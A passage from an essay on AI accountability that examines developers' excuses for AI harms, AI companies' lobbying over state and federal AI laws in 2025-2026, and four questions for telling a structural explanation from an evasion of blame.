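Companies can also shift blame onto their customers. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* accuses Altman of deflecting blame for the mental health risks of OpenAI's products onto users. It compares this to how talk of responsible shopping has distracted people from climate policy.

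### Four excuses from developers

Engineers have more control than a car's backup driver, but less than a chief executive. Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, argue that the AI industry treats developers as central to its business but marginal as moral agents, and that this is unjustifiable. Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025) reports four excuses they discuss and their replies:

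| Excuse | Reply |
|---|---|
| Intention: "I'm only responsible for the intended use." | If you can foresee misuse, you should design against it. |
| Ignorance: "I can't predict how people will use it." | The people who choose and refine the data are best placed to predict this. |
| Compulsion: "My employer told me to." | Developers often decide important details themselves, such as the threshold at which a program flags someone. |
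| Inevitability: "Progress always brings some bias and unemployment." | If you expect a harm, you have more reason to reduce it. |

A company that calls a harm inevitable is making the structural excuse on a small scale. The reply that the company could have reduced the harm works for bias, which a developer can measure and often reduce. It is weaker for unemployment, because one developer can do little about that.

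Griffin interviewed more than 40 senior developers for her doctorate. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she says that some of them resist by deliberately doing bad work or by claiming that an unethical request isn't technically feasible. So they have more discretion than the excuse that they had no choice suggests, though an engineer who has to lie to refuse a request has little freedom.

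Griffin would place legal responsibility on companies or their chief executives, but she also expects developers to account for their choices. She mentions the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which an algorithm rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. Someone had set the algorithm's parameters, but she says the public debate never considered the developers. She also thinks companies benefit from treating developers as replaceable "code monkeys" who don't ask ethical questions.

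### What blaming one company leaves in place

Defenders of structural explanations can reply that blaming a company doesn't stop the next disaster. Suppose a court jails the head of an AI company after a disaster and the company goes bankrupt. Its rivals hire its engineers, buy its computers and compete for the same investors. Unless something else changes, the rivals are under the same pressure to hurry.

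A prison sentence for one executive might frighten the others, which would change their incentives. Punishment, regulation and liability are all ways of changing a structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe included legal liability among the institutions that could help. Marin argues in *Structural Responsibility* that agents are responsible for unjust structures because their place within those structures gives them the power to transform them.

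This is a good defence of the scholars who write about structural risk. But it doesn't protect a company that blames the race in public and opposes the regulation that these scholars recommend.

### Lobbying over AI law

A company that lobbies is trying to change the rules it competes under, so we can ask what changes it sought.

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in its proposals for a national AI plan. It also argued that the race with China would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American developers could not rely on fair use of copyrighted work. OpenAI was using the race to argue for looser rules that would make it easier to race.

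That spring, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass it. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The fund later targeted Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

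Companies in the same race lobbied on opposite sides, so the race can't have determined their positions. Anthropic's position may be self-interested too, since a law that requires safety plans adds little work for a company that already publishes them, but it would still be a choice.

A company that opposes a safety law can't defend itself by saying it can't slow down alone, because the law would bind its rivals too. It wouldn't bind foreign rivals, though, and competition from them is a serious reason to oppose a law that would stop American companies from training new models. That competition is a poor reason to oppose a law that makes them publish a safety plan.

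Companies can have good reasons to oppose a particular bill. Fifty different state laws would be a nuisance, and a single federal law might be better. But the moratorium would have blocked the state laws without putting a federal one in their place.

A defender of the structural account could add that competition also pushes companies to lobby, because a company that stays out of politics lets its rivals shape the rules. This explains why companies lobby, but not why they lobby against safety rules. The Senate vote also shows that companies don't always get what they want. McKeown replies that people who try to perpetuate an injustice may deserve blame even when they fail.

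The charge is therefore fair against some companies for some campaigns. Altman's 2026 suggestion of a liability law counts in OpenAI's favour, but it doesn't change what the company asked for in 2025.

### Telling an explanation from an evasion

Four questions help when somebody blames an AI harm on incentives:

1. Who could have changed the incentives? The answer has to be an agent, such as a company or a parliament, and not "the industry".
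2. What did they do? They may have proposed a rule, supported one, fought one or ignored the problem.
3. Does the speaker still want someone to investigate individuals? An explanation that makes an inquiry seem pointless is suspicious.
4. Would the speaker's remedy bind the speaker?

The explanation "Competition made Uber cut corners" fails the first two tests. It would pass both if we added that Uber's own managers set the targets and removed the second operator.

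The charge is fairly weak against the employees who signed the 2026 letter, because the joint slowdown they wanted the US government to prepare for could bind their own employers. They did not discuss what those employers had lobbied for, however. The charge is stronger against Wang, because he called for change across the industry without asking the government to make Meta slow down.

A speaker who fails these tests may still be right about the incentives. If a speeding driver blames a crash on a dangerous junction, the police should charge him and the council should fix the junction.
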